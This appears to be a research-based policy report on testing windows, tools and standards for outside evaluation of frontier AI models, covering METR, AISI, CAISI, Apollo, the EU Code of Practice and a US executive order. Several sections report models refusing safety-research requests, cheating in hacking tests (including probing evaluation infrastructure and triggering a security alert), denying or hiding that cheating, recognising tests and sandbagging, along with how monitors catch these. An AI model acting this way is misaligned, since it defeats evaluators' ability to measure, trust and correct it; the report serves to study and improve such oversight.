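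- Models had generally done worse in messy real situations than on tests. Earlier ones could finish hour-long coding tasks but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

The argument depended on OpenAI's unverified assurances and did not cover algorithmic breakthroughs or unusually large increases in compute. METR also noted that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months.

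In late June 2026, about two months after the forecast period ended, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours under its usual rule for cheating. This is below the worst case for April, so the projection held under that rule. The estimate implies that the horizon had doubled about every three and a half months since GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, slightly faster than the four-month trend. But METR didn't trust the figure enough for this to be a real test of the projection. The confidence interval runs from 5 to 40 hours, and both of METR's alternative estimates are far above 20 hours.

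METR also changed its task suite between the two measurements. The new suite raised METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent and for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11 percent. If the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also rose by 55 percent, it would be about 4 hours 11 minutes, and the doubling time from that model to GPT-5.6 Sol would be five months instead of three and a half.

Time horizons since 2024 also grew faster on the new suite, doubling every 89 days, compared with every 109 days on the old one. Over 210 days, roughly the span of METR's projection including the 60-day allowance, the faster rate gives a time horizon about 35 percent longer, so the choice of tasks can affect how cautious a forecast looks.

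Errors in the underlying tests can also distort the trend. If METR had measured every model at half its real ability, its estimates of ability would be too low, but the growth rate would still be correct. If newer models lose more from a small budget than older ones, as AISI found for hacking, the estimated growth rate would also be too low. METR's check on token budgets suggests that this was not a large problem for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

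For GPT-5.6 Sol, the argument was weaker because METR had no reliable measurement to compare with the trend. METR used the long-term trend and benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. That judgement may well be right, but an evaluator can't use a trend to find out whether a model has departed from it, so the judgement had to rest mainly on OpenAI's scores.

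### Declining to conclude

Apollo Research received two early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026. It found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often included suspicions that it was being tested. Apollo thought that learning much more would require substantial further experiments, which it expected to take a significant amount of time, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo helped write a statement, published by Anthropic, that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

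AISI did report after three working days that it had found no case in which the same model, Opus 4.6, sabotaged AI safety research. It warned, however, that the model might behave differently when it detected a real opportunity for sabotage. When asked which of two conversations was a test, Opus 4.6 answered correctly 80 percent of the time. AISI had found that earlier Claude models could also tell such tests from real use.

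Both decisions are defensible. AISI had a narrower question, and some of its findings were useful even if the model suspected a test. For example, Opus 4.6 refused 26 percent of requests to help with safety research, compared with about 60 percent for its predecessors. Apollo was looking for hidden misalignment, and good behaviour is very weak evidence against that when the model suspects a test. If Apollo had published its clean preliminary result as an assessment, readers could have taken it as reassurance.

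Apollo's refusal kept weak evidence from looking strong, but it didn't produce better evidence or more testing time. Readers know about the refusal only because Anthropic included it in the system card. If other evaluators have dropped tests for lack of time and nobody reported it, the published record will make the testing look more conclusive than it was.

### What more days would not fix

METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 11, 71 and over 270 hours) all came from the same runs. They differ so much partly because it has very few long tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more.

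Suppose a model makes six runs on each of those five tasks. Of the 30 runs, it completes 6 without cheating, fails 14 and cheats successfully in 10. Its success rate is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 30 percent if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 53 percent if cheating counts as success. If the rate on the longest tasks is above 50 percent, the fitted curve may not fall to 50 percent within the suite, and the time horizon must then be extrapolated to tasks longer than any in it. Discarding the cheating runs also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks.

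Running the same tasks again would not show which figure was right, because the model would probably cheat again. METR would have to close the loopholes or change the instructions, since it believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. Engineers with an extra week might repair a few tasks, but they would still need to check that the repaired tasks were fair and rerun other models on them for comparison.

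A model can also be too capable for the test suite to measure, even if it never cheats. According to Metavert, METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and said this was the most it could measure without new tasks. An evaluator who ran the five longest tasks a hundred times each would learn precisely how well the model does on those five, but little about how it does on 30-hour tasks in general.

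METR had estimated this ceiling in November 2025, when it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It imagined an agent that did as well on each task as the best model it had tested. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the tasks that might be faulty, and METR considered both figures too high because the method favored lucky runs. The 20-hour limit in METR's forecast was therefore already longer than any time horizon it had shown its tasks could measure. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) states that most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that METR needed to build much longer ones.

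METR had wanted broader changes since at least April 2025, when, according to TechCrunch, it wrote in its o3 report that testing capabilities before release was not enough to manage the risks. OpenAI's summary of that report says outsiders can give only limited assurances if they test a model after training has finished. It suggests that stronger assurances may require testing during development, checking for sandbagging and accounting for known gaps in elicitation.

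## Can automation and shared tools make a short window enough?

Automation and shared tools can save evaluators months of set-up work and most of the hours they would spend reading transcripts, so they can get more done in a short window when a new model resembles earlier ones. The tools help much less when the existing tasks are too easy for a model or its interface is unfamiliar. They also add a risk, because a fault in shared software can mislead every evaluator at once.

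### One task from loading to score

A reusable test suite keeps tasks, models and scoring separate, so an evaluator can test a new model without rewriting the tasks. AISI released its toolkit, Inspect, to the public in spring 2024. An Inspect evaluation combines a dataset of test items, a solver that produces an answer to each item and a scorer that grades the answers.

AISI's *Tutorial* includes a capture-the-flag exercise, a common hacking test in which a model has to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. It runs as follows:

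1. Inspect loads an item from the dataset, with the instructions, the files and the correct flag.
2. It starts a sandbox, an isolated Linux machine, and copies the files into it.
3. It sends the instructions to the model, which replies with a command. Inspect runs the command in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model chooses its next command.
4. The model submits an answer. It has up to three tries, and Inspect ends the attempt after 30 messages.
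5. The scorer checks whether the answer contains the flag.
6. Inspect saves the messages, commands, score and timing in a log.

Inspect can run evaluations without anyone watching. It handles the differences between developers' APIs, so an evaluator can test another developer's model by changing one setting. A single command can run many tasks on several models in parallel. If something interrupts the runs, repeating the command continues them from where they stopped, which saves some of the time that METR loses to broken infrastructure.

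Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, according to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. Evaluators can use a simple container for ordinary tasks and a more strongly isolated virtual machine for dangerous ones. AISI has helped CAISI, METR and Apollo Research adopt these sandboxes.

### What AISI opened in June 2026

Inspect alone is not enough to run a large evaluation, so in June 2026 AISI published an Engineering Playbook describing the rest of its system, with code for some of it. The playbook has five layers. Evaluate is the testing framework, and Isolate covers the sandboxes. Connect sits between researchers and the companies whose models they query, and lets an institute audit the queries and control their cost. Run covers the machines, data and computing power researchers use. Scale covers hosting the largest downloadable models on supercomputers.

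The Inspect framework could save a new evaluator a lot of time. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Apollo Research gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". But that trial took longer than almost any access window with a published length, so evaluators need to adopt such tools between launches.

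### METR's move to Inspect

METR switched to Inspect for Time Horizon 1.1, which it published in January 2026. It had previously used Vivaria, a platform it built in 2023. To check whether the switch changed its results, METR used both platforms to run five models on its old tasks.

| Model | Time horizon on Vivaria | Time horizon on Inspect | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
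| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher task scores on Vivaria than on Inspect, probably because Vivaria's harness and prompts suited them slightly better. METR reported no significant difference for the other three models. It also ran three models on the new, larger suite and got almost the same results on both platforms. For example, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect.

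METR could make this comparison without a deadline because the models were already public. A team that changed platforms in the middle of a ten-day window would have trouble telling whether a low score came from the model or the new software.

### Letting models read the transcripts

Reading transcripts takes a lot of time, and AI models can now do much of it. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking exercises by agents based on nine models. Many of the transcripts were as long as a novel. Even at ten minutes each, one person would need about 27 working weeks to read them all.

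AISI analysed the transcripts in bulk and found several reasons for failure that a pass rate would not have shown. One agent refused the task in 10 percent of its attempts, and another set off the provider's misuse detector in 30 percent. Two agents used a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although the harness instructions required one in every turn. An evaluator who finds such problems early in the window can still try to fix them.

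Staff from AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations have since published a shared method in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026). They demonstrate it by building a scanner, a program that searches transcripts for a particular behaviour, in this case refusals. They first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous", but models refused in too many different ways. They got far better results with a language model, whose labels matched a researcher's on 99 percent of 400 samples when it sorted the transcripts into four categories.

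The researcher still had to label this scanner's validation samples by hand. The researcher also found that some models avoided a task by claiming it was unsolvable, so the definition of a refusal had to change. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to validate a scanner again whenever they change the model that reads for it.

Cheating and sandbagging are harder to detect than refusals. METR (2025) built MALT, a collection of 10,919 labelled transcripts, to measure how well AI monitors detect the two behaviours. The best monitors caught 80 to 90 percent of the bad runs while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the harmless ones.

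Suppose a model cheats in 40 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor flags 34 of those (85 percent) along with 48 harmless runs. People can check the 82 flagged transcripts in about 20 hours at 15 minutes each, compared with 250 hours for all 1,000. But the monitor misses six runs with cheating. If those are successes on the few longest tasks, they can change the time horizon a lot, so people should probably also read all the successful runs on those tasks.

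The monitors may do worse in real tests. MALT contains few natural examples of worrying behaviour, and METR produced most of the sandbagging examples by telling a model to underperform, which often made the sandbagging obvious. Seeing the model's reasoning helped the monitors a lot in detecting sandbagging, but little in detecting cheating, which usually shows up in the code.

CAISI has used AI reviewers on its old transcripts because it had too many for people to read. According to Hamin and Edelman's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (CAISI, 2025), three models read each transcript along with information about the intended solution, and the system averages their confidence that the agent cheated. CAISI found successful cheating in at least 0.3 percent of all runs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and at least 4.8 percent on an internal test. In the internal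 test, agents crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the scoring software accepted the crash as a solution.

### Automated behavioural audits

Evaluators can also automate some of the scenario writing for alignment tests. In an automated behavioural audit, one AI model plays the user and simulates the tools, while another judges how the tested model behaves. This lets a small team try hundreds of situations in a few days and spend its time on the worrying ones.

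The accuracy of such audits is hard to measure because nobody has a list of a new model's hidden tendencies to check them against. Researchers can create such a list with an auditing game, in which one team makes models that hide something and another team tries to find it. AISI used a game like this to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging.

A model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had tested in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. If a model can recognise the test environment, running more scenarios in it won't fix the problem.

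### Every model tried to cheat

In July 2026, AISI found that all the frontier models it had analysed sometimes cheated, or tried to, in its hacking tests, although it had not prompted any of them to. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to a goal through an out-of-scope or prohibited action. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems other than the target, including the one they were running on.

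The rates in AISI's study range from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. An AI monitor produced these figures, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts.

In one case, AISI accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model tried to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure by running code on an outside service, which set off a security alert. AISI reports that no damage was done. A setup error can therefore cause a security problem as well as a false failure, and staff may have to interrupt other tests to deal with it.

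To find cheating, human reviewers have to compare what a model did with the rules of the task. They can't save time by asking the model whether it cheated. When AISI asked, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading only the models' reasoning didn't work well either, because models often cheated without mentioning it there, and some considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

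If checking a flagged run takes half an hour, one person would need more than four working days to check the 67 flagged runs from GPT-5.4. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. More reviewers could share the work, but they would need to know the tasks well enough to recognise a shortcut. AISI manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations, and to its knowledge no model has successfully cheated in the results it reports. It warns that these reviews delay reliable results, and that pressure to move quickly may make them hard to do properly.

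### Joint testing by national institutes

Government institutes can work out some of their methods together before a new model arrives. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, as it was then called, ran its first joint exercise in November 2024. Members tested a model on both Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean testing platform unrelated to the Chinese developer of the same name. They debugged the code together and compared how their choices affected the results.

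After another exercise in February 2025, the network tested AI agents for fraud, cyberattacks and leaks of sensitive information. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists participants from nine members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

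An institute that has already settled how to score an answer or translate a task doesn't have to do that during an access window. Smaller institutes probably gain the most, since they can't afford to build everything themselves. But the exercises don't give any member earlier access to a model, and institutes still need staff who can apply a shared method at short notice.

### New interfaces and new tasks

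Shared tools often need repairs when a developer changes how its models work. AISI's change log for Inspect includes a fix for Google's Gemini models, whose long replies had been stopping at an output limit. A tester using an older version might have marked a reply as a failure because it was cut short. Old models can also require changes to the tools, which is partly why METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 for Time Horizon 1.1. The harness would have needed significant changes to run them.

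For public models, Inspect's more than 240 contributors can find and fix such problems. An evaluator testing an unreleased model may be the first outsider to use a new interface, and a non-disclosure agreement may prevent them from describing it in a public bug report. They then have to fix any problems themselves during the window.

Evaluators cannot measure what a model can do beyond their hardest task, whatever toolkit they use. METR added 73 tasks from its existing collection for Time Horizon 1.1. It had left them out of its original estimates because they had not yet passed its quality checks. Inspect lets people attempt the same tasks as models, which helps evaluators measure how long the tasks take humans, but it doesn't reduce the time an expert needs to complete a 20-hour task.

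The ten-day example from earlier gives a rough idea of how much time tools can save. If they halved the time for everything except the two days of elicitation, the test would take six days. Even with no elicitation, it would take four days and would not fit into three.

### When everyone uses the same tools

Agreement between evaluators is weaker evidence when they use the same software. CAISI, METR and Apollo Research all use Inspect. Its creator, JJ Allaire, has said that developers including Anthropic and Google DeepMind use it too, according to hamel.dev's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*.

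Suppose three evaluators each have a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it only 0.8 percent of the time. But if half of each evaluator's risk comes from a fault in shared software, all three miss it about 10 percent of the time. Three evaluators finding nothing would then be only slightly more reassuring than one evaluator finding nothing with software that lacked the fault.

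Default settings can spread in the same way. The 30-message limit in AISI's tutorial is fine for a short example, but an evaluator who copied it into a serious hacking test would stop a model after about 15 actions, whereas Irregular allows 1,000 turns. Some of Inspect's scoring functions use the tested model to grade its own answers unless the evaluator chooses another grader.

Evaluators can also share assumptions about safety. The settings behind AISI's July 2026 security incident were internet access and disabled cyber safeguards. AISI described these settings as common practice in frontier evaluations, so other evaluators could have had a similar incident.

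These risks are a reason to vary the setup, but probably not to abandon shared tools. Many more people are looking for faults in Inspect than in software that one small team wrote for itself. Inspect also works with different harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, so evaluators can share sandboxes and logs while running models in different ways. If a surprising result matters to a release decision, a second evaluator could repeat a few of the most important tasks on another platform, as the network did in its first exercise.

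### Training to the test

If evaluators reuse the same public tasks, models may learn the answers. Solutions can end up in training data by accident, or a developer can train on similar tasks to get a better score. Agents can also look up answers during a test. CAISI cites an experiment in which blocking a site that hosted many benchmarks lowered a model's performance by about 15 percent.

A developer may prefer a low score on tests of dangerous capabilities. It could make a model look safer than it is by training it to refuse the questions in a well-known biology test, or to answer them badly, without removing the underlying knowledge. An evaluator could detect this with private questions on the same subject. If the developer had trained the model only to refuse, an evaluator could also detect it with a helpful-only version of the model.

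Evaluators therefore keep many tasks private. METR released MALT transcripts only for tasks that were already public, 169 of the 403. CAISI suggests that test designers consider sharing solutions only on request. But other evaluators can't save time by reusing private tasks. A practical compromise is to share the software and some public tasks for checking that everything works, but keep private the tasks used to judge whether a model is dangerous. The private tasks would also have to be replaced regularly, so someone would still need to write new ones before the next model arrives.

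## What minimum time and resources do laws and standards ask for?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has set a fixed minimum number of days for outside testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest, giving at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations. AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, or 15 percent of that. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order allows the government to test a model for up to 30 days before a limited release, but only if the developer agrees.

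### The EU's 20 business days

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet those duties. Companies that don't sign it must show that they comply with the Act in some other way. The testing rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which its drafters wrote with about 5 to 15 companies in mind. The signatories include Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to a copy of the Commission's list on the website AI for Less Suffering, and xAI signed the safety chapter. Anthropic also signed, but Meta refused in 2025.

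Appendix 3.4 lists what signatories have to give the teams that evaluate their models.

| Resource | What the team has to get | Number given |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough to design or adapt, debug, run and analyse the evaluations | At least 20 business days, as an example |
| Compute | An adequate budget, including for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs | None |
| Staff | Adequate staffing; for outside evaluators, the developer may rely on their own assurance | None |
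| Engineering | Adequate budgets and support, including to find and fix bugs or refusals that lower scores | None |

The Code requires the time allowed for an evaluation to be appropriate for the risk, the method and how new the method is. As an example, it says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks" and methods. A developer could argue for less time for a quick, familiar test, and an evaluator could argue for more for a new method. Charnock and colleagues describe the 20 days as a requirement for most evaluations, which is firmer than the Code's wording. Still, a signatory that allows much less for an ordinary evaluation would need a good reason.

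The clauses on compute and engineering have no numbers, but they are stricter than the time clause in one respect. Both use the word "including", which the Code's glossary defines as introducing the minimum that a term requires. An adequate compute budget therefore has to allow for re-runs, and adequate engineering support has to be enough to find and fix faults. Suppose a developer gives an evaluator five days because the tests are automated, and a third of the runs crash on the last day. The developer might be able to defend the five days under the time clause but would have trouble explaining why nobody could repeat the failed runs.

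Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to use state-of-the-art elicitation and at least match what people who might misuse the model could do, for example by adjusting compute, rate limits, harnesses and tools or by fine-tuning the model. Developers have reported flexible token limits in hacking tests and results from five attempts in weapons-related tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

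The Code assumes that outsiders trying to steal a model could include about ten experienced professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. It gives no such estimate for people who misuse a model, but if a similar group spent three months getting dangerous help from one, it could put in more than 600 person-days. Five evaluators working for 20 business days would put in 100. They wouldn't have to match the group's hours, because they may have better tools and the developer's advice, but 20 days could still be too short to test for this kind of misuse.

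Signatories must also leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and that margin has to cover uncertainties including under-elicitation. A developer that allowed little testing time should therefore leave a wider margin, but the Code has no formula for how wide it should be.

### When signatories have to use outside evaluators

Appendix 3.4 applies first to a developer's own teams. With two exceptions, Appendix 3.5 also requires signatories to use qualified, independent outside evaluators and give them adequate access, information, time and other resources.

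A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the Code's full risk assessment or was on the market before the Code came out. The new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, and the developer must know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. This exemption could cover a small update, but is unlikely to cover a model that a company advertises as its most capable yet.

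A developer can also go ahead without an outside test if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator. It then has to account for the missing test when it judges the risk. If every qualified evaluator is busy until after the launch, the developer can probably still release the model on time.

The Code doesn't entitle any particular evaluator to access a model. If a developer gave METR 20 days and AISI three days to test for the same risk, METR's work alone might meet the requirement.

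Outside testing is also supposed to continue after release. Unless the model is exempt as a similarly safe model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the released version, its reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. These tests could find abilities that a short pre-deployment test missed.

### Reporting and enforcement

Signatories have to tell the EU's AI Office what access and resources their internal teams and outside evaluators had. They do this in a report due by the time the model goes on the market, although the AI Office can accept most of it up to 15 business days later. The AI Office could therefore learn how long outside evaluators had with every signatory's models. The public may not learn this, because companies only have to publish a summary when it is necessary for assessing or reducing risk, and the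 summary can describe the results in general terms.

The AI Act's rules for these models took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, get access to models or order recalls until a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months before those powers began. It is still unclear how the Commission will treat a signatory that gives an evaluator 10 business days instead of 20. The AI Office will also need staff who can judge whether a test was adequate. When the Code came out, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

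### Standards proposed by evaluators and researchers

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, published in 2025, sets out "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. Several METR staff are among its authors. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 requires that evaluators get "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever they are testing. Evaluators and developers still have to agree on what "sufficient" means. Where relevant, the standard also recommends giving evaluators the system prompt (the model's standing instructions), information about the model's training, the developer's own test results and known vulnerabilities, which can save days of work. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, evaluators should be able to as well.

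Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels of their own. Each includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Access to the model | Time | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, several checkpoints, a helpful-only version and visible reasoning | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning and log-probabilities | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capabilities |
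| AL3 | The model's full internal states | More than 20 business days | A step change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

They consider AL1 the minimum for frontier models under the Code and AL2 within reach for companies today. They acknowledge that they relied on public information about current practice and that people can reasonably read the Code differently.

The time frames are the weakest part of the proposal. AL1 and AL2 have the same minimum, but the paper says evaluators have too little time to rerun tests or design new ones at AL1, and enough at AL2. Log-probabilities can save time at AL2, but fine-tuning takes extra time, and the paper notes that evaluators typically need longer to use deeper access. By that reasoning, AL2 should have a longer minimum than AL1.

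The paper also gives reasons against long testing windows. The developer has to supervise the evaluators for longer and may have to delay the release, and the model may change so much over 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the released version.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels for audits of both a company's safety practices and its models. AAL-1, the lowest, would take a few weeks to a few months and cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. AAL-2 would take months and cost around $1 million or more. The two highest levels, which are not yet feasible, involve multi-year or continuous oversight and could cost several million dollars a year. All the cost estimates are very uncertain. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They warn that an AAL-1 audit can't detect capabilities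 that require sophisticated elicitation.

They also want auditors to have generous rate limits and enough compute to run tests in parallel and repeat them, but they don't suggest an amount. Any fixed amount could soon be out of date. A suite of hacking tests like AISI's now costs a small fraction of what even the cheapest audit costs, but with a billion tokens per attempt it would cost more than the upper estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit.

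In March 2024, METR (2024) aimed for an example test protocol that a small team could complete in around a month with a few million dollars. That is about as long as twenty business days, but the budget is several times the estimate for AAL-1. METR's protocol was meant to limit catastrophic risk from models acting on their own, a more ambitious goal than AAL-1's limited assurance.

Government institutes have also published guidance for outside evaluators in the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It doesn't cover agentic tests or red-teaming, which are among the slowest kinds of testing. Participants in a discussion that AISI summarised did not settle what evaluators should do first when money, people and time are limited.

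### Up to 30 days for the American government

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the main American text that mentions a testing period. President Trump signed it on June 2, 2026. It told several agencies to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

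The 30 days in the order are a maximum. A developer could offer two days, or none, because the order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) omits the words "up to" and describes "a window of 30 days".

Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the American maximum is about as long as the EU's example. But the American period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the general release. Government testers could therefore have more time before the public gets the model, if the developer lets them continue.

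The order is also much narrower than the EU's Code because it defines covered models by their hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are covered, so outsiders can't judge whether 30 days would be enough to run the tests.

The order sets no minimum for staff or compute, and it depends on existing funding. The Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for the tests. It warned that the review might be too short to identify risks and that major developers might decline to take part. But the government has other ways to pressure developers. According to the same analysis, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.

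The framework was due by August 1, and Stanciuc reported that the White House had finalised one by early August. The White House has not published the text, so outsiders can't tell whether it sets a minimum or keeps only the 30-day maximum. In September, the White House reportedly asked to let American agencies test new models first, which suggests that officials wanted time with the models but doesn't indicate how much.

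On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that includes provisions on auditors. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by January 31, 2027. Neither deadline guarantees auditors a set number of days with a new model.

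### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets no minimum testing time or compute. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing catastrophic risks. A company could comply by disclosing that outside evaluators had three days to test the model, or that none were involved. New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027 and closely follows California's law, sets no minimum either.

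California's SB 53 could still make a minimum enforceable if a developer committed to one, because developers have to follow the frameworks they publish. METR (2025) has written a template framework based on SB 53 and the EU's Code, with a section on adequate evaluation resources. If a developer used it to promise outside evaluators 20 business days and then gave them five, California could seek a penalty. But a developer that expects to be short of time has little reason to make such a promise.

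American law doesn't require AI companies to let outsiders test a model before release. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that nobody was forcing companies to work with outside experts. According to the Congressional Research Service, some proposed federal legislation would require pre-release evaluations of certain models.

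### How actual windows compare with 20 days

Most outside evaluators with a published figure have had half of the EU's 20 business days or less.

| Evaluator and model | Weekdays | Share of 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 15% |
| CAISI, Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 | 25% |
| AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | At most 5 | At most 25% |
| SecureBio, GPT-5.5 | 6 | 30% |
| METR, Claude Opus 5.5 | 10 | 50% |
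| METR, GPT-5 | About 15 | About 75% |

If METR kept access to GPT-5 until the day before the launch, it had the full 20 days, counting only weekdays. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no frontier company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 business days.

A company that gives evaluators a short access window may still comply with the Code, because the 20 days cover designing and analysing an evaluation as well as running it. Evaluators can do some of that work before they get the model or after their access ends. With Opus 4.6, AISI would have needed 17 business days of work outside its access window to reach 20. AISI prepares tests in advance, but it can't debug a harness with a model it doesn't yet have, and analysis finished after the launch can't affect the decision to release.

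An outside evaluator's testing period is also only part of the developer's evaluation. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 throughout its training, so its own staff probably had far more than 20 business days. But under the Code, a long internal evaluation doesn't replace adequate time for outside evaluators.

Twenty business days would be hard to fit into current release schedules. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart in September 2026. If METR had tested each model for the 20 business days before its launch, the two tests would have overlapped by about a week, and METR would have had to divide its staff between them. Starting the second test earlier would not have avoided the overlap unless METR had also finished the first one early, and it would probably have meant testing a less finished checkpoint.

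## How could a sufficient testing effort be defined?

A minimum number of days is easy to write into a rule and to check, but it doesn't measure how hard evaluators tested the model. Suppose two evaluators each have ten business days with the same model. One has six engineers, a working harness and no cap on tokens. The other has one engineer and an API that allows only a few million tokens an hour. Both would satisfy a ten-day rule. The same ten days would also allow less testing as tasks get longer.

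Evaluators can measure effort more directly by checking whether a model's score has stopped rising, working out what each success costs, matching the budget to what an attacker could spend, or counting the hours of skilled engineering.

### When more compute stops helping

AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets". A budget would be large enough if more compute no longer let the model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solvable only if the model solves it in at least two separate attempts, which rules out a single lucky success.

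The rule that McFadyen and colleagues use for a plateau, a gain of less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, works as follows. If y(*B*) is the success rate in percent with a budget of *B* tokens, the gain at the limit is

g = (y(*B*) − y(*B*/2)) / log₁₀(2)

The top line is the gain from the last doubling of the budget. Dividing it by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, converts it into a gain per tenfold increase. Here are two hypothetical models:

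| Token limit | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 18% | 41% |
| 20 million | 24% | 42% |
| 40 million | 30% | 42% |
| Gain at the limit, per tenfold increase | 20 points | 0 points |

Model B has levelled off, but Model A is still improving, so its 30 percent is a lower bound and the evaluator should try a larger budget.

The reliability of this result depends partly on the number of attempts. If the evaluator made 100 separate attempts at each budget, Model A's last rise, from 24 to 30 percent, could be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference is 6.3 points. The evaluator would need about 850 attempts at each budget for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of that size.

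Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by measuring the success rate at every budget from the same long runs, as AISI and METR do. For example, an evaluator could make 100 attempts, each with a limit of 40 million tokens, and record how many tokens each successful attempt took. If 24 succeed within 20 million tokens and 6 more succeed later, those 6 would have counted as failures under the lower limit. This method needs at most 4 billion tokens, compared with 7 billion for separate attempts at all three budgets.

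Showing that a curve has stopped rising is still harder than showing that it is rising. Model B had no successes after 20 million tokens, but with 100 attempts, the true share of late successes could be as high as 3 percent. That would be a gain of about 10 points per tenfold increase in tokens, ten times the threshold. To rule out a gain above the threshold with 95 percent confidence, the evaluator would need about 1,000 attempts without a late success. McFadyen and colleagues call their threshold a descriptive convention. A regulator using it as a pass mark would also have to set a minimum number of attempts.

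Some evaluators may never see scores plateau. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and reports that performance rose with compute, with no observed plateau. Evaluators can then report only a lower bound and how fast the score was still rising. AISI is also trying to forecast results at large compute budgets from smaller runs, but whether this works is an open question.

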